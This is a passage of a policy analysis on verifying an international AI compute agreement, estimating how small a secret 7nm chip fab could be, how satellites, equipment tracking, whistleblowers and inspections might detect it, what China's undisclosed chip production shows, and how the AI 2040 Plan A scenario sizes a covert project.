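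Memory may be the tightest constraint. An A100 has five working stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so making 360,000 similar chips a year would take 1.8 million stacks. The line couldn't make these itself, so its operator would need a large stockpile, a supplier willing to falsify its records, or a second secret factory. A chip with slower memory would have the same rating in H100e but would spend more time waiting for data.

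### How small is small?

When TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in 2020, it planned a capacity of 20,000 wafers a month. The secret line would have a twentieth of that capacity. It would cost more than a twentieth as much, because it would need at least one of every kind of machine, and some of them would stand idle for much of the day. No company would choose to make chips this way, but a government that wanted the chips badly enough might accept the cost.

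The line could need very few lithography machines. Suppose, using round numbers for illustration, that each wafer needs 80 passes and a DUV machine handles 200 wafers an hour. The line's 1,000 wafers a month would then need 80,000 passes, which would take one machine 400 of the month's roughly 720 hours. One machine would be enough in theory, but an operator would want several, because different layers suit different machines and a single breakdown would otherwise stop production. An overseer who tracks lithography machines therefore has to notice when a handful are missing.

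The line's power use might also be modest. At 1,500 kilowatt-hours per wafer, again an assumption, making 1,000 wafers a month would draw about 2 megawatts on average. The true figure would be higher, because the clean room's air system has to run no matter how few wafers are made. Even at several times this load, the fab's electricity records would look like those of many other mid-sized factories.

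### What the expert judgements rest on

Koopmanschap and Barten write that covert fabs cannot make frontier AI chips today because "the required complexity and size make their construction infeasible". They expect this to hold in the coming years. Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), call the supply chain "hard to clandestinely replicate". They point to its few suppliers and think that only two or three plants can run the 5nm process behind most AI chips. They add that China's emerging domestic supply chain is an exception of sorts. The same passage on the website of the 2025 book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies lacks this caveat.

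These documents provide less independent support than their number suggests. Scher is the lead author of both the MIRI agreement and the earlier report with Thiergart. That report also says a covert supply chain would be very difficult to build, but only in a short note without a detailed argument. Koopmanschap and Barten take their framework partly from the MIRI agreement. None of these documents estimates the size of the smallest fab that could be useful to a violator.

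The argument that secret production is too technically complex is convincing for frontier chips. A state would need EUV machines, which only one company sells. The argument is weaker at 7nm, because SMIC already makes such chips with DUV machines. A state that owned suitable machines also wouldn't have to replicate the whole supply chain. It would need one fab, along with parts, materials and memory. Even that is probably out of reach for a country with no chip industry.

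Even at 7nm, production is hard for a company that works in the open. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Huawei planned a 2026 chip less powerful than its best existing one, which may mean that SMIC and other Chinese fabs were struggling to make high-performance chips in quantity. A secret fab would face the same difficulties with fewer engineers and less help.

Scale is a weaker reason to doubt that a secret fab is feasible. Commercial fabs are enormous because they have to compete on cost. A secret fab doesn't, so it could be smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten themselves expect covert fabs to become feasible as the amount of compute needed for a violation falls. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, governments would have to monitor any cluster of more than 16 H100e, or about 51 chips of the A100's class. The secret line could make that many from two wafers. A cluster that small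 may be harmless, but breaking a strict rule could take far fewer chips than a commercial fab produces.

The experts say least about detection. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that even if covert fabs became feasible, they would be larger and easier to find than the smallest data centres capable of a violation. This is plausible for small violations, since a fab needs every kind of chipmaking machine, while a data centre with 1,000 H100e needs only about a megawatt. The comparison changes for a fab that runs for years, because at the same power per H100e, one year's output from the secret line would draw about 113 megawatts, far more than the fab itself. However, the owner could spread those chips over many sites but could not easily divide the fab.

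The claim that nobody can secretly make *frontier* chips is therefore much better supported than the claim that nobody can secretly make *useful* ones. The strength of the second claim depends heavily on the country, and it is weakest for a country that already has experienced chip engineers, a stock of DUV machines and its own memory industry.

### A secret building or a secret inside a known one

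A violator might be able to use an existing fab instead of building a new one. Many fabs make simple chips for cars and household appliances, and an agreement that covers only AI chips might leave them out. Some of these fabs have DUV machines that can also print 7nm layers. If one began making AI processors, the overseer would already have an innocent explanation for its power use, deliveries and staff, and satellite images would show only a known fab.

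An overseer would need other signs. Printing a fine layer in several passes requires more etching and thin-film deposition, so inspectors would have reason to visit a fab with far more etching and deposition machines than its declared products require. They would also have reason to visit one that bought equipment for testing very large processors. Inspectors could also ask to see partly finished wafers, as they would in a declared AI chip fab.

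Those checks require a right of entry, so the definition of a declared fab matters. Scher and colleagues would monitor plants that are "potentially producing" AI chips as well as those known to make them. To address the threat of secret 7nm production, monitoring would have to include fabs with suitable DUV machines, whatever their owners say they make. The Additional Protocol is similarly broad, as Baker notes that states with one have to declare even the non-nuclear buildings on a nuclear site.

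A wider definition brings more companies under inspection, many of which have nothing to do with AI and have trade secrets to protect. But it closes what looks like the easier route to secret production, since hiding advanced work inside a known fab avoids most of the traces that building a new one would leave. The reports about China's chip industry in the next section are relevant to both routes.

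### Satellites

Wasil and colleagues list chip factories among the sites that satellites could detect by their appearance or heat. Commercial satellites can distinguish objects less than a metre across, and the IAEA routinely uses their images to check what states report and to plan inspections. The private Open Nuclear Network used such images to show new tunnelling and drilling at Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site.

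But Lop Nur was already famous, and watching a known site is much easier than finding an unknown one. Scher and Thiergart think satellites could detect the construction of fabs and data centres within a year of a decision to look, but warn that data centres can be hard to tell from other industrial buildings. The same is probably true of a small fab. Other sensors can detect underground construction, though they may not reveal its purpose.

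A secret fab is hard to identify with a single detection method. Suppose that a country has one secret fab among 10,000 industrial buildings, and that image analysis flags 90% of fabs but also 1% of other buildings. The analysis would produce about 100 false alarms, so any one flagged building would have less than a 1% chance of being the fab. If purchase records provided a second, independent test with the same error rates, only about one other building would be flagged by both tests, while the fab would have an 81% chance of being flagged by both. Inspectors could easily visit those buildings.

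The arithmetic assumes that the two tests fail independently, which they might not if a government were trying to defeat both, but the principle is sound. Baker compares using the two tests together to screening for a disease, where doctors use a cheap test on many people and a more accurate one on the few who might be ill. An agreement can also make satellite monitoring more reliable. US–Soviet treaties banned interference with it, including the use of nets to cover mobile missiles.

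### Tracking machines and purchases

Tracking chipmaking machines is the most promising way to detect a secret factory, because toolmakers know what they have sold. As with chips, an overseer could subtract the machines it can account for from the number sold. Because machines last much longer than chips, Scher and colleagues would control sales of machines more strictly than sales of chips, even between members of their proposed agreement. They worry that a country might join, build up its chip industry and then leave.

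Some proposals would miss a 7nm line. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) recommends watching for new fabs and restricting critical inputs such as EUV machines and silicon wafers. The line in the calculation above uses no EUV machine and too few wafers to notice. A useful register would have to include DUV machines, and preferably etching and inspection machines. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include export controls on fab equipment.

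Governments already have some experience with this kind of monitoring. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran had to report a wide range of nuclear-related purchases to an oversight body, as Baker explains. An unreported purchase was therefore suspicious in itself. The US State Department's Blue Lantern programme checks some arms exports before it grants a licence and again after delivery, and Wasil and colleagues credit it with uncovering violations of export law.

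The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that gaps in servicing rules and in checks after sale let Chinese fabs keep restricted chipmaking machines running. The committee favours a tough policy on China, and its finding concerns export controls rather than hidden fabs. But if governments cannot control who maintains a machine in a known fab, they will have more trouble with a machine they have lost track of. An overseer would need toolmakers to report parts and service visits as well as sales.

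Domestic toolmakers are a more lasting problem. Foreign sales and customs records do not cover machines that a country makes for itself. The Chinese lithography machines described in the first section may still be far from being able to print AI chips. But as they improve, the subtraction will become less reliable unless inspectors can also visit the factories that make these machines.

### Engineers and whistleblowers

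Scher and Thiergart estimate that hundreds to thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI development, chip design or chip manufacturing. They think a state would struggle to produce the most advanced chips without them. Intelligence agencies could notice if several of these experts left their jobs and stopped publishing or travelling. Tracking experts is less effective for 7nm chips, because many more engineers have worked on that process, which TSMC has sold since 2018. It is also intrusive, since nearly everyone being watched would be innocent.

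Some of the staff might report the fab themselves. Suppose that it employs 500 people, each with a 0.5% chance of telling inspectors in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 92%

If the government chooses loyal staff and frightens them, the annual chance that any one employee informs might fall to 0.05%, and the chance that someone at the fab does to 22%. Nobody knows the true chance per person, which matters much more than the exact number of employees. A larger fab would have more potential informants, which is another reason a small one is harder to find.

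Wasil and colleagues propose rewards, legal protection and anonymous ways to report for whistleblowers. They cite three whistleblowers who revealed that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused up to $58 billion of customers' money a day. The bank paid $415 million to settle the case, and the whistleblowers received $83 million. This is good evidence that money can encourage people to report a company to a government that wants the information, but we can learn little from it about people who would have to betray their own government.

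Wasil and colleagues recognise that a determined state could stop employees from contacting inspectors, and suggest regular in-person interviews. But inspectors can interview only people they know about. They could speak to engineers at declared fabs and toolmakers, some of whom may have former colleagues who moved to an unexplained project. Baker and colleagues note that whistleblowers and custody records could still expose AI development spread over many small sites, which would be harder to detect with satellites and inspections.

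### Challenge inspections

A satellite image or an informant's story may not convince other governments, so inspectors need challenge inspections, which are visits on short notice to places the state has not declared. The Additional Protocol gives nuclear inspectors this power, usually with 24 hours' notice for the sites a state has to report. Baker reports that the IAEA took samples at three suspected sites in Iran and found processed uranium at all of them, which Iran struggled to explain.

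Short-notice inspections work better for fabs than for stores of chips. A government could empty a warehouse overnight, but a production line has large, delicate machines, fixed pipes for dangerous gases and a purpose-built clean room. Inspectors who arrived within a day or two would probably find much of it in place. If the agreement required every such fab to be declared, an undeclared one would itself be a violation, so inspectors would have little need to prove what it had made.

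Getting access to a suspected site is the harder part. In the 1970s, the Soviet Union rejected American proposals for inspections because it feared espionage. Under the treaty to ban all nuclear tests, which has not entered into force, an inspection would need approval from at least 30 of the 51 members of the executive council. In Scher and colleagues' draft, challenge inspections need approval from an Executive Council that at first contains only the United States and China, and its active decisions need consensus. Unless the detailed rules made an exception, each country could block an inspection of its own territory. A refusal would be suspicious, but the other side would have to rely on its own intelligence to decide what to do.

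### Years of exposure

Unlike a diverted chip, a new fab has to stay secret for years before it is of any use. TSMC's first Arizona fab took more than three. If the overseer has a chance *p* of finding a secret fab in any one year, and the years are independent, the chance that it survives *n* years is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a secret fab takes three years to build and then runs for one year. If the chance of detection is 20% each year, the fab has a 41% chance of staying secret for all four years. That chance falls to 6% if the yearly risk is 50%, and rises to 81% if the yearly risk is 5%. The actual risk would vary over time, and would probably be highest while heavy machines were arriving.

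There is no good estimate of *p* for a small fab. The nuclear record cannot supply one because fabs differ too much from nuclear facilities in size, equipment and products. *Additional research for Plan A*, a supplement to a policy scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, reports that team members had different intuitions about covert AI projects in general and remain substantially uncertain.

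The calculation also assumes that the overseer watches from the first day of construction. A state that built its fab before an agreement began would already be past the years when detection was most likely. The overseer would then have to look for evidence in spare parts, memory chips, staff and the AI chips themselves, or in old satellite images and sales records made when nobody was looking for a secret fab.

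## What has China's chip industry shown about undisclosed production?

China's chip industry is the closest real example of advanced chip production that outsiders have had to discover. In 2019, the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, which meant suppliers needed a licence to sell it controlled goods. The United States has tightened the rules several times since. Chinese firms have therefore had good reason to hide which factories make advanced chips, who owns those factories and where their machines came from.

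China's chipmakers broke no promise by staying silent, because no treaty obliges them to declare their output. Inspectors also had no right to enter their fabs, so the record mostly shows what journalists, analysts and export-control officials notice without cooperation. Under a treaty, overseers would have more rights, but a violator would also try harder to hide its production.

### The 7nm chip in a Huawei phone

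On 29 August 2023, Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro, a smartphone with a 7nm processor designed by Huawei and made by SMIC. US controls had aimed to stop both firms at 10nm. *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, explains how SMIC got past them. SMIC had no EUV machines, but it could legally buy the equipment it needed for 7nm because the US rule set a presumption of refusal only for items "uniquely required" at 10nm and below. Few machines meet that test, since fabs can sometimes reuse more than 90% of their equipment from one generation to the next. In about six months from November 2020, US officials approved 188 licences, worth nearly $42 billion, for SMIC's suppliers. The government therefore knew a good deal about what SMIC was buying, but it could not tell from a list of machines which chips SMIC would make.

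According to CSIS, SMIC was selling simpler 7nm chips for cryptocurrency mining before the phone came out, by July 2022 and possibly a year earlier.

Anyone could buy Huawei's phone and open it. The processor showed how far SMIC's process had advanced, and the memory came from SK Hynix, which said that it no longer did business with Huawei and was investigating. But a single processor does not show how many others failed on the same wafer. When Huawei put a new processor in its next phone, the Pura 70, Fortune (2024) recalled that analysts had suspected SMIC could not produce such chips at scale. Outsiders could not tell whether Chinese chipmakers had since solved that problem or accepted higher costs.

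A government that made AI chips for a hidden data centre would not sell them in shops, so its overseers could not count on this kind of evidence.

### Fabs under other firms' names

In 2023, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, warned that Huawei was building secret chip plants across China under other firms' names. TRT World, drawing on a Bloomberg report, says Huawei had acquired at least two plants, was building three more and was receiving an estimated $30 billion from the state. The association's members include Huawei's competitors, so the claim needed independent support.

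In May 2025, the Financial Times published satellite images of three new plants in the Guanlan area of Shenzhen. According to heise online's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer*, construction had begun in 2022, and the newspaper had also visited the area and spoken to people close to the manufacturers. Two of the plants formally belong to SiCarrier, which makes chipmaking machines, and SwaySure, a state-owned memory maker, as The Asia Business Daily's *Building an 'AI Supply Chain' in Shenzhen with Equipment, Design, and Production* reports. The first public warning came about a year after construction began, and the images came two years after that. The images confirm that large factories were built, but the link to Huawei depends mainly on the newspaper's sources.

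Huawei has denied operating such a network and having any affiliation with SiCarrier, which TrendForce describes as a spin-off from a Huawei laboratory. But a company can direct factories without owning them. In February 2025, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told President Xi that he was leading more than 2,000 companies towards at least 70% self-sufficiency in chips by 2028, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. For chip accounting, who owns a factory matters less than what it makes.

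### Two SMIC buildings with one production line

*Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) describes two SMIC fabs joined by a bridge, with an overhead track that carries wafers between them. They operate as one fab, but US regulators treat them as two. One makes advanced processors and is on the Entity List. The other is declared to run only older processes, so it can import many machines that the first cannot.

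Patel and colleagues, who work for the research firm SemiAnalysis and want tighter controls, infer that SMIC shares machines across the bridge. This is plausible, but a photograph of the bridge does not show what crosses it. They describe a similar arrangement in Huawei's alleged network, where Pengjin, an unlisted company, was building its clean room across the street from PXW, a listed maker of advanced chips. A buyer can also have machines delivered to a warehouse and move them later.

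Even so, the purchases were too large to miss. Patel and colleagues estimated that the network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking machines in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, enough to make it the world's fourth-largest buyer. But sales records did not show where every machine ended up. An agreement could avoid the bridge problem by treating connected buildings as one site and letting inspectors into all of it.

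### Processors from TSMC

Many of Huawei's AI processors came from Taiwan. TSMC made them for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and they ended up with Huawei. Epoch AI estimates the total at roughly $500 million of 7nm wafers in 2024.

The analysts who reported the scheme at first underestimated its size. In October 2024, Patel and colleagues wrote that Huawei had obtained "thousands" of wafers, a fairly low volume compared with SMIC's production of Ascend processors. Eleven months later, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) put the total at more than 2.9 million processors. A wafer has room for at most 106 processors of this size (about 6.65 square centimetres each), so 2.9 million would need at least 27,000 wafers. The later article says this "die bank" (a stockpile of dies, or bare processors) supplied Huawei through 2024 and 2025. According to Epoch AI,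 a teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip in 2025, also found TSMC processors inside.

Strictly speaking, this was diversion, because the processors came from a known fab that had records of making them. Those records did not identify the real customer. A register that tracked each processor to a declared data centre would have shown that millions were missing.

### Hua Hong's 7nm line

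In March 2026, Reuters reported that Hua Hong, China's second-largest chipmaker, was preparing a 7nm process at a plant in Shanghai. At the time, SMIC was the only Chinese firm with a 7nm process. The report, published in Hindustan Times as *China's Hua Hong readies 7 nm AI chip*, relied on four unnamed people. Hua Hong and Huawei did not respond to requests for comment.

Hua Hong's website lists the plant, Fab 6, as a maker of 22nm and 28nm chips. This illustrates how a known fab could hide advanced production, although Hua Hong had no duty to update the website and had not yet started volume production. Research on the process had begun only the year before. The news probably came out early because several firms were involved. SiCarrier and other Chinese toolmakers supported the work, and the chip designer Biren was using the line for a prototype.

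Reuters could not determine how Hua Hong had developed the process, which companies had supplied the machines or how efficient the line was. Two of its sources said the planned capacity was a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. If that means 3,000, and each wafer yields as many processors as in the previous section's example, the line could make between about 63,000 and 340,000 H100e a year before packaging losses, depending on the yield. The sources revealed the line before it was running, but they did not provide the production figure that an inventory would need.

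### The alleged network of 11 fabs

In July 2026, several outlets reported that Huawei effectively controls at least 11 fabs. *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* (Amir, 2026) took the claim from the website Blocks & Files, which had drawn on media reports and posts by analysts. More than a year earlier, DIGITIMES had relayed the same number from two South Korean outlets, which cited industry sources and attributed the fabs to seven companies.

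The new part was a memory plant, which Li (2026), in *Huawei reportedly backs 12-inch DRAM fab to reduce memory dependence*, describes as a joint project of Huawei, SwaySure and the Chinese government in Shenzhen. *China’s Memory Manufacturing Push* cites industry sources for a planned capacity of 140,000 wafers a month, but adds that nobody has independently confirmed the plan. An article quoted in Slashdot's *Is Huawei Building Its Own DRAM Fab?* traces many of the technical details to a single account on X, so the number of headlines doesn't show how strong the evidence is.

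Huawei denies the claims. Amir considers the US Entity List the strongest support for them, because the listings imply that American investigators regard the companies as one network. The listings are some evidence, but the public cannot see what the investigators relied on, and part of it may have been the same press reports.

Even if the number is right, it doesn't count only AI chip fabs, since DIGITIMES lists memory, phone chips and chips for connected devices among the products. An overseer would still need to know which of the 11 fabs can make AI processors and how many wafers each processes.

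### How many Ascend chips does Huawei make?

The estimates for 2024 differ by a factor of about 2.5. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cites a report that Huawei made 200,000 Ascend 910Bs that year, while Patel and colleagues later counted 507,000 Ascends of all types. For 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast 805,000 and Epoch AI estimates 800,000. Analysts in this field borrow from one another, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Epoch's model of memory supply uses SemiAnalysis data, and ChinaTalk takes its Ascend figures from Epoch.

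The forecasts for 2026 mostly start from high-bandwidth memory, which both SemiAnalysis and Epoch consider the bottleneck. Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks before US controls took full effect at the end of 2024. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung delivered seven million of these in the month between the announcement and the deadline. A 910C carries eight stacks of 16 gigabytes, so 13 million stacks are enough for about 1.6 million chips.

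Epoch AI works out how much of the stockpile remained at the start of 2026. It assumes that Huawei received 80% of the stacks, and that packaging ruined a fifth of those it used. Huawei had by then made about 300,000 910Bs, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs from this stockpile:

stacks received = 13 million × 0.8 = 10.4 million

stacks used = (300,000 × 4 + 610,000 × 8) ÷ 0.8 = 7.6 million

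chips still possible = (10.4 million − 7.6 million) × 0.8 ÷ 8 = 280,000

The result is sensitive to the first assumption. If Huawei had received 70% of the stacks instead of 80%, the remainder would have been enough for only 150,000 chips.

Epoch then adds smuggled memory. It looks for unusual jumps in revenue at two Samsung distributors allegedly involved in smuggling, and converts the excess into memory at an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte. Epoch calls this part highly speculative. Including the smuggled memory raises the 910C figure for 2026 to 430,000 and adds 80,000 newer chips.

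| Forecast for 2026 | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 910Cs with Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory | 250,000–300,000 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Ascends with Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | All Ascends | 1.5 million |

The two groups agree closely on what China's own high-bandwidth memory could support. But Epoch's total is about six times higher, and half of it comes from Huawei's Ascend 950PR, which Patel and colleagues had not included. They had considered slower memory unsuitable for leading language models. Huawei then designed the 950PR with slower memory, for the part of an AI model's work that depends least on memory speed, and reportedly planned to ship 750,000 in 2026. An estimate based on one scarce component fails if the manufacturer can redesign the chip to avoid it.

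Epoch converts the 1.5 million chips to 880,000 H100e, less than 4% of what it expects Nvidia to ship that year. The Wall Street Journal also reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million. Such targets are easy to misread because some are given in dies rather than chips. *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, gives Huawei's target for the year as 1.6 million dies, which would be enough for only about 800,000 chips because the 910C and the 950 each contain two.

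Estimates based on fabs and machines give much higher limits. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have capacity for 60,000 wafers a month at 7nm and below in 2026, enough for tens of millions of Ascend processors a year if SMIC made nothing else. AEI calculates that Chinese firms bought about 90 immersion DUV machines, the type suitable for 7nm, in 2024 alone, and estimates that these could support several million 7nm wafers. Both figures show that China has plenty of potential capacity, but they are little help in estimating how many AI chips it has made.

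### China's own lithography machines

Most of the DUV machines in Chinese fabs come from ASML. They need specialised maintenance about every six months, and ASML often provides it on site, according to AEI. While this continues, a foreign company has regular contact with many of the machines that a secret 7nm line would need.

Chinese replacements would remove that source of information. Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai company spun out of SiCarrier, has co-developed China's first advanced DUV machine. SMIC is testing it, and so is Huawei on its own production lines, according to The Next Web's *China’s answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports*. The machine still depends on German lenses. AEI describes a machine in testing at SMIC, apparently the same one, as a 28nm design that SMIC is trying to use for 7nm and possibly 5nm. Being in testing does not mean it can run reliably all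 day, but a 28nm design is well ahead of the 90nm that McGuire thought an all-Chinese fab could manage in late 2025.

In December 2025, news reports described a Chinese prototype of an EUV machine. Epoch AI, writing in 2026, still expects that China will probably not succeed in building its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030, and that SMIC will not get beyond a 5nm-class process before then. If that is right, outsiders learned of the prototype years before it could contribute to chip production. Domestic DUV machines are a more immediate concern for chip accounting than EUV machines because they are much closer to use.

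### Did outsiders detect the production?

Outsiders have mostly been able to detect undisclosed chip production in China. They found SMIC's 7nm chips, the Guanlan plants, the TSMC processors and Hua Hong's new line, after delays ranging from months to about three years. No single method was enough to find them all, and the evidence came from products on sale, satellite images, machine sales, trade bodies and people inside the industry. Outsiders were much less successful at establishing who controlled a fab, and the claim about 11 fabs remains unconfirmed.

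This record probably overstates how well outsiders would detect a treaty violation. Like the nuclear record, it includes only the projects that someone noticed. The known projects were also large. Even Hua Hong's planned line is several times the size of the 1,000-wafer line in the previous section. And the firms were trying to evade export controls rather than inspectors. They sold their chips openly, bought billions of dollars' worth of foreign machines and worked with outside customers, all of which a secret military programme could avoid or reduce.

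### Could they measure its volume?

China's chip industry has shown that outsiders can estimate undisclosed production only roughly. ChinaTalk's 90% range for all the AI chips that Chinese companies had designed and sold by spring 2026 is 560,000 to 1.1 million H100e. That is a gap of 540,000 H100e, or 27 times the 20,000 H100s in the first section's example of a large training run. Much of the gap comes from uncertainty about how to convert Huawei's chips into H100e, which inspectors could reduce by testing a few of them. The number of chips is harder to determine from outside because it depends on yields, memory stocks and smuggling that the companies do not disclose.

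ChinaTalk's total also leaves out some smaller designers, including Tsingmicro and Sunrise, which have each shipped at least 10,000 chips but have not published the specifications needed for a conversion. Several other Chinese chip designers plan to go public, and ChinaTalk expects their prospectuses to give better sales figures.

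## How does investment in declared production limit hidden capacity?

Outsiders have struggled to measure undisclosed chip production, but they may still be able to work out an upper limit for it. One hope is that a large declared industry would keep any hidden one small. There are four separate reasons to think so:

- A machine that is busy in a declared fab cannot also be making chips in a secret one.
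- Declared fabs reveal how well a country's engineers can make chips, and a secret fab is unlikely to do better.
- If declared production grows, a fixed number of hidden chips becomes a smaller share of the total.
- A country that can get chips lawfully gains less by cheating.

### Machines in open use

An overseer who knows how many lithography machines exist can calculate a ceiling for secret production:

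hidden output ≤ (known machines − machines verified in declared use) × output per machine

Suppose that toolmakers have sold 100 DUV machines suitable for 7nm chips, and that inspectors have verified 95 of them at work in declared fabs. By the round numbers used earlier for a small secret line (200 wafers an hour and 80 passes per wafer), a machine that never stopped could process 1,800 wafers a month. The five missing machines could process 9,000. With 60 processors per wafer, a yield of 50% and 0.315 H100e per processor, the ceiling is

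9,000 × 12 × 60 × 0.5 × 0.315 ≈ 1 million H100e a year

Real output would be lower, because machines stop for maintenance and a secret fab would need many other tools. Some of the missing machines may be in scrapyards. But each missing machine adds about 200,000 H100e a year to the ceiling, so inspectors would have to account for almost every machine, well over 95% of them.

They would also have to check what the machines do. If the 95 declared machines spent only 90% of their working hours on declared wafers, the unexplained hours would equal the full-time work of 9.5 machines, nearly twice the capacity of the five missing ones. The wafer counters that Baker proposes would help because they record how much a machine is used as well as whether it is present.

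Other inputs may set a lower ceiling. Suppose that the same country also has some packaging equipment and high-bandwidth memory that inspectors cannot account for:

| Unaccounted input | Chips it could support in a year |
|---|---|
| 5 lithography machines | 3.2 million |
| Packaging equipment | 500,000 |
| 1 million memory stacks, at five per chip | 200,000 |

The scarcest input, here memory, sets the limit, so the country could make at most 200,000 chips of this design, or 63,000 H100e. Patel and colleagues likewise expected memory to hold back Huawei in 2026. But Huawei switched to slower memory for one of its chips, which shows that a memory limit holds only for a particular design. Lithography is harder to design around because every advanced chip needs it.

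The formula doesn't include investment. Investment can help indirectly, because when declared fabs are short of machines, a buyer that leaves one idle or sends it elsewhere gives up a lot of revenue. But it also increases the number of machines that inspectors have to track. If the industry grew from 100 machines to 1,000 and inspectors still verified 95%, 50 machines would be unaccounted for instead of five. Inspectors would need to verify 99.5% to keep the ceiling on hidden capacity where it was.

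### Machines that nobody sold

The formula fails if a country makes its own lithography machines and doesn't report them. If it had built ten in addition to the 100 in the example, 15 machines would be outside declared use, but inspectors would still calculate five.

China's prototype EUV machine shows that such a project can stay out of public view for some time. OODA Loop's *How China built its ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival the West*, relaying a Reuters investigation, says that former ASML engineers built the prototype in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen and completed it in early 2025. Reuters reported on it that December. The machine nearly fills a factory floor. It had not yet produced a working chip, so it hadn't added to China's output. Intelligence agencies may have known about it before the Reuters report.

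An overseer could respond by monitoring the factories that make lithography machines and the few companies that supply their lenses and lasers. This applies the same subtraction one step up the supply chain. It works as long as the country's machines need foreign parts, as China's DUV machines do for now.

### What declared fabs reveal about skill

An overseer who suspects there is a secret fab has to guess its yield. With no other information, a cautious overseer would assume that almost every processor works. For the line of 1,000 wafers a month described earlier, that gives an upper limit of about 227,000 H100e a year before packaging. If the country's best declared fab gets a yield of 50% on similar chips, a more plausible limit is 113,000. If its yield is 20%, the limit falls to about 45,000. Knowing the declared fab's yield is therefore most useful when the country's engineers are still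 having trouble with the process.

Declared fabs also show which processes a country has mastered. If none of them can make chips more advanced than 7nm, a secret 3nm fab is unlikely, because its engineers would have to solve problems that the country's declared industry had not.

But an operator that understates the yield of a declared fab both hides working processors there and makes the overseer underestimate the output of any secret fab. This argument therefore depends on the full accounting of rejected processors described earlier. A secret producer might also use partly defective processors that a company would throw away, which would give it a higher effective yield than a commercial producer.

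A more serious objection is that engineers learn by making chips. If a country's open fabs raise their yield from 20% to 50%, and some of their engineers then move to a secret line, that line could make 2.5 times as many working chips with the same machines. The former ASML engineers in Shenzhen show how much skill people can carry from an open company to a secret project.

A declared industry also supports local suppliers of chemicals and spare parts, and makes purchases for secret fabs harder to notice. An order for ten etching machines would be a strong warning sign in a country with no fabs but routine in a country with 20, where some of the machines could go to a secret fab after delivery.

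These side effects matter most in countries that are new to chipmaking. China already has thousands of experienced engineers, so further declared production there adds less to what a secret fab could do. In a country without a chip industry, the first declared fab might give workers the skills that a secret one would need. Parties to an agreement who want to limit hidden capacity would therefore have reason to put new fabs where the industry already exists.

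### The covert project in AI 2040

The most detailed case for letting chip production grow under inspection is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, with its research lead, Thomas Larsen, as lead author. The scenario is a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the United States and China put nearly all AI chips under joint supervision and delay superintelligence until 2040, about ten years later than the authors would otherwise expect. Chip production continues to grow throughout.

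The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the scenario, summarises its methods in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments would order chip companies to supply only licensed customers, and auditors in the factories would check that they did. Investigators would search for existing chips by looking for large data centres and following sales records. Both countries would then move their chips to licensed data centres that the other could inspect. Alexander says the team expects to find 98.5% of existing chips.

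The paper also estimates how many chips China could hide if it began a competent diversion effort a year before the deal and the United States carried out its own side of the plan competently. Under these assumptions, China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% range) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median estimate is about 1.5 million H100e.

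One branch of the scenario follows a Chinese covert project with fewer chips. In a comment on the scenario, the AI Futures Project gives it about 500,000 H100e, compared with about 200 million in the whole world at the start of 2029:

500,000 ÷ 200,000,000 = 0.25%

The median does not allow for the chance that someone detects the project, which may explain part of the difference. Applied to a world stock of 200 million H100e, the published figures give:

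| | Hidden share | Hidden H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Covert project in the scenario | 0.25% | 500,000 |
| Median estimate | 0.75% | 1.5 million |
| Upper end of the 80% range | 1.4% | 2.8 million |
| Alexander's summary | 1.5% | 3 million |

The share therefore differs sixfold between the scenario and its summary. Alexander's figure is slightly above the authors' 80% range, so it is better read as a cautious assumption than as their central estimate.

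### Why the project takes so long

One reader calculated that the covert project in the scenario does not reach superintelligence until about 2044, and asked why it would need more than ten years for work that the leading developers could have finished in one. The AI Futures Project replied that compute drives much of AI progress and the covert project has very little. About half of the world's 200 million H100e would be used for AI research, so the project would have one two-hundredth as much research compute as everyone else combined.

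If progress were proportional to compute, one year of work would take the covert project 200 years. A delay of about 14 years fits better if the speed of progress rises with the square root of compute, since √200 is about 14. This is only a rough check on the scenario, because the team combines a model of AI progress with a model of secret sites, and because the covert project could read the algorithms that developers publish under Plan A instead of discovering everything itself.

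Under the proposal, most progress during the deal should therefore come from larger amounts of monitored compute, with algorithms improving slowly. A covert project can copy a published algorithm but not a data centre. Increasing declared production thus has a second purpose, which is to let monitored developers advance in a way that a secret one cannot easily follow.

In the scenario, governments are very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists, partly because they have reliable lie detectors and can monitor AI use without exposing private data. One author puts the chance of such lie detectors at about two-thirds in a world that pauses AI development at the level of top human experts. Even without them, the AI Futures Project thinks someone would very likely detect a project this large, though it is less sure. It expects that further work could greatly improve the analysis.

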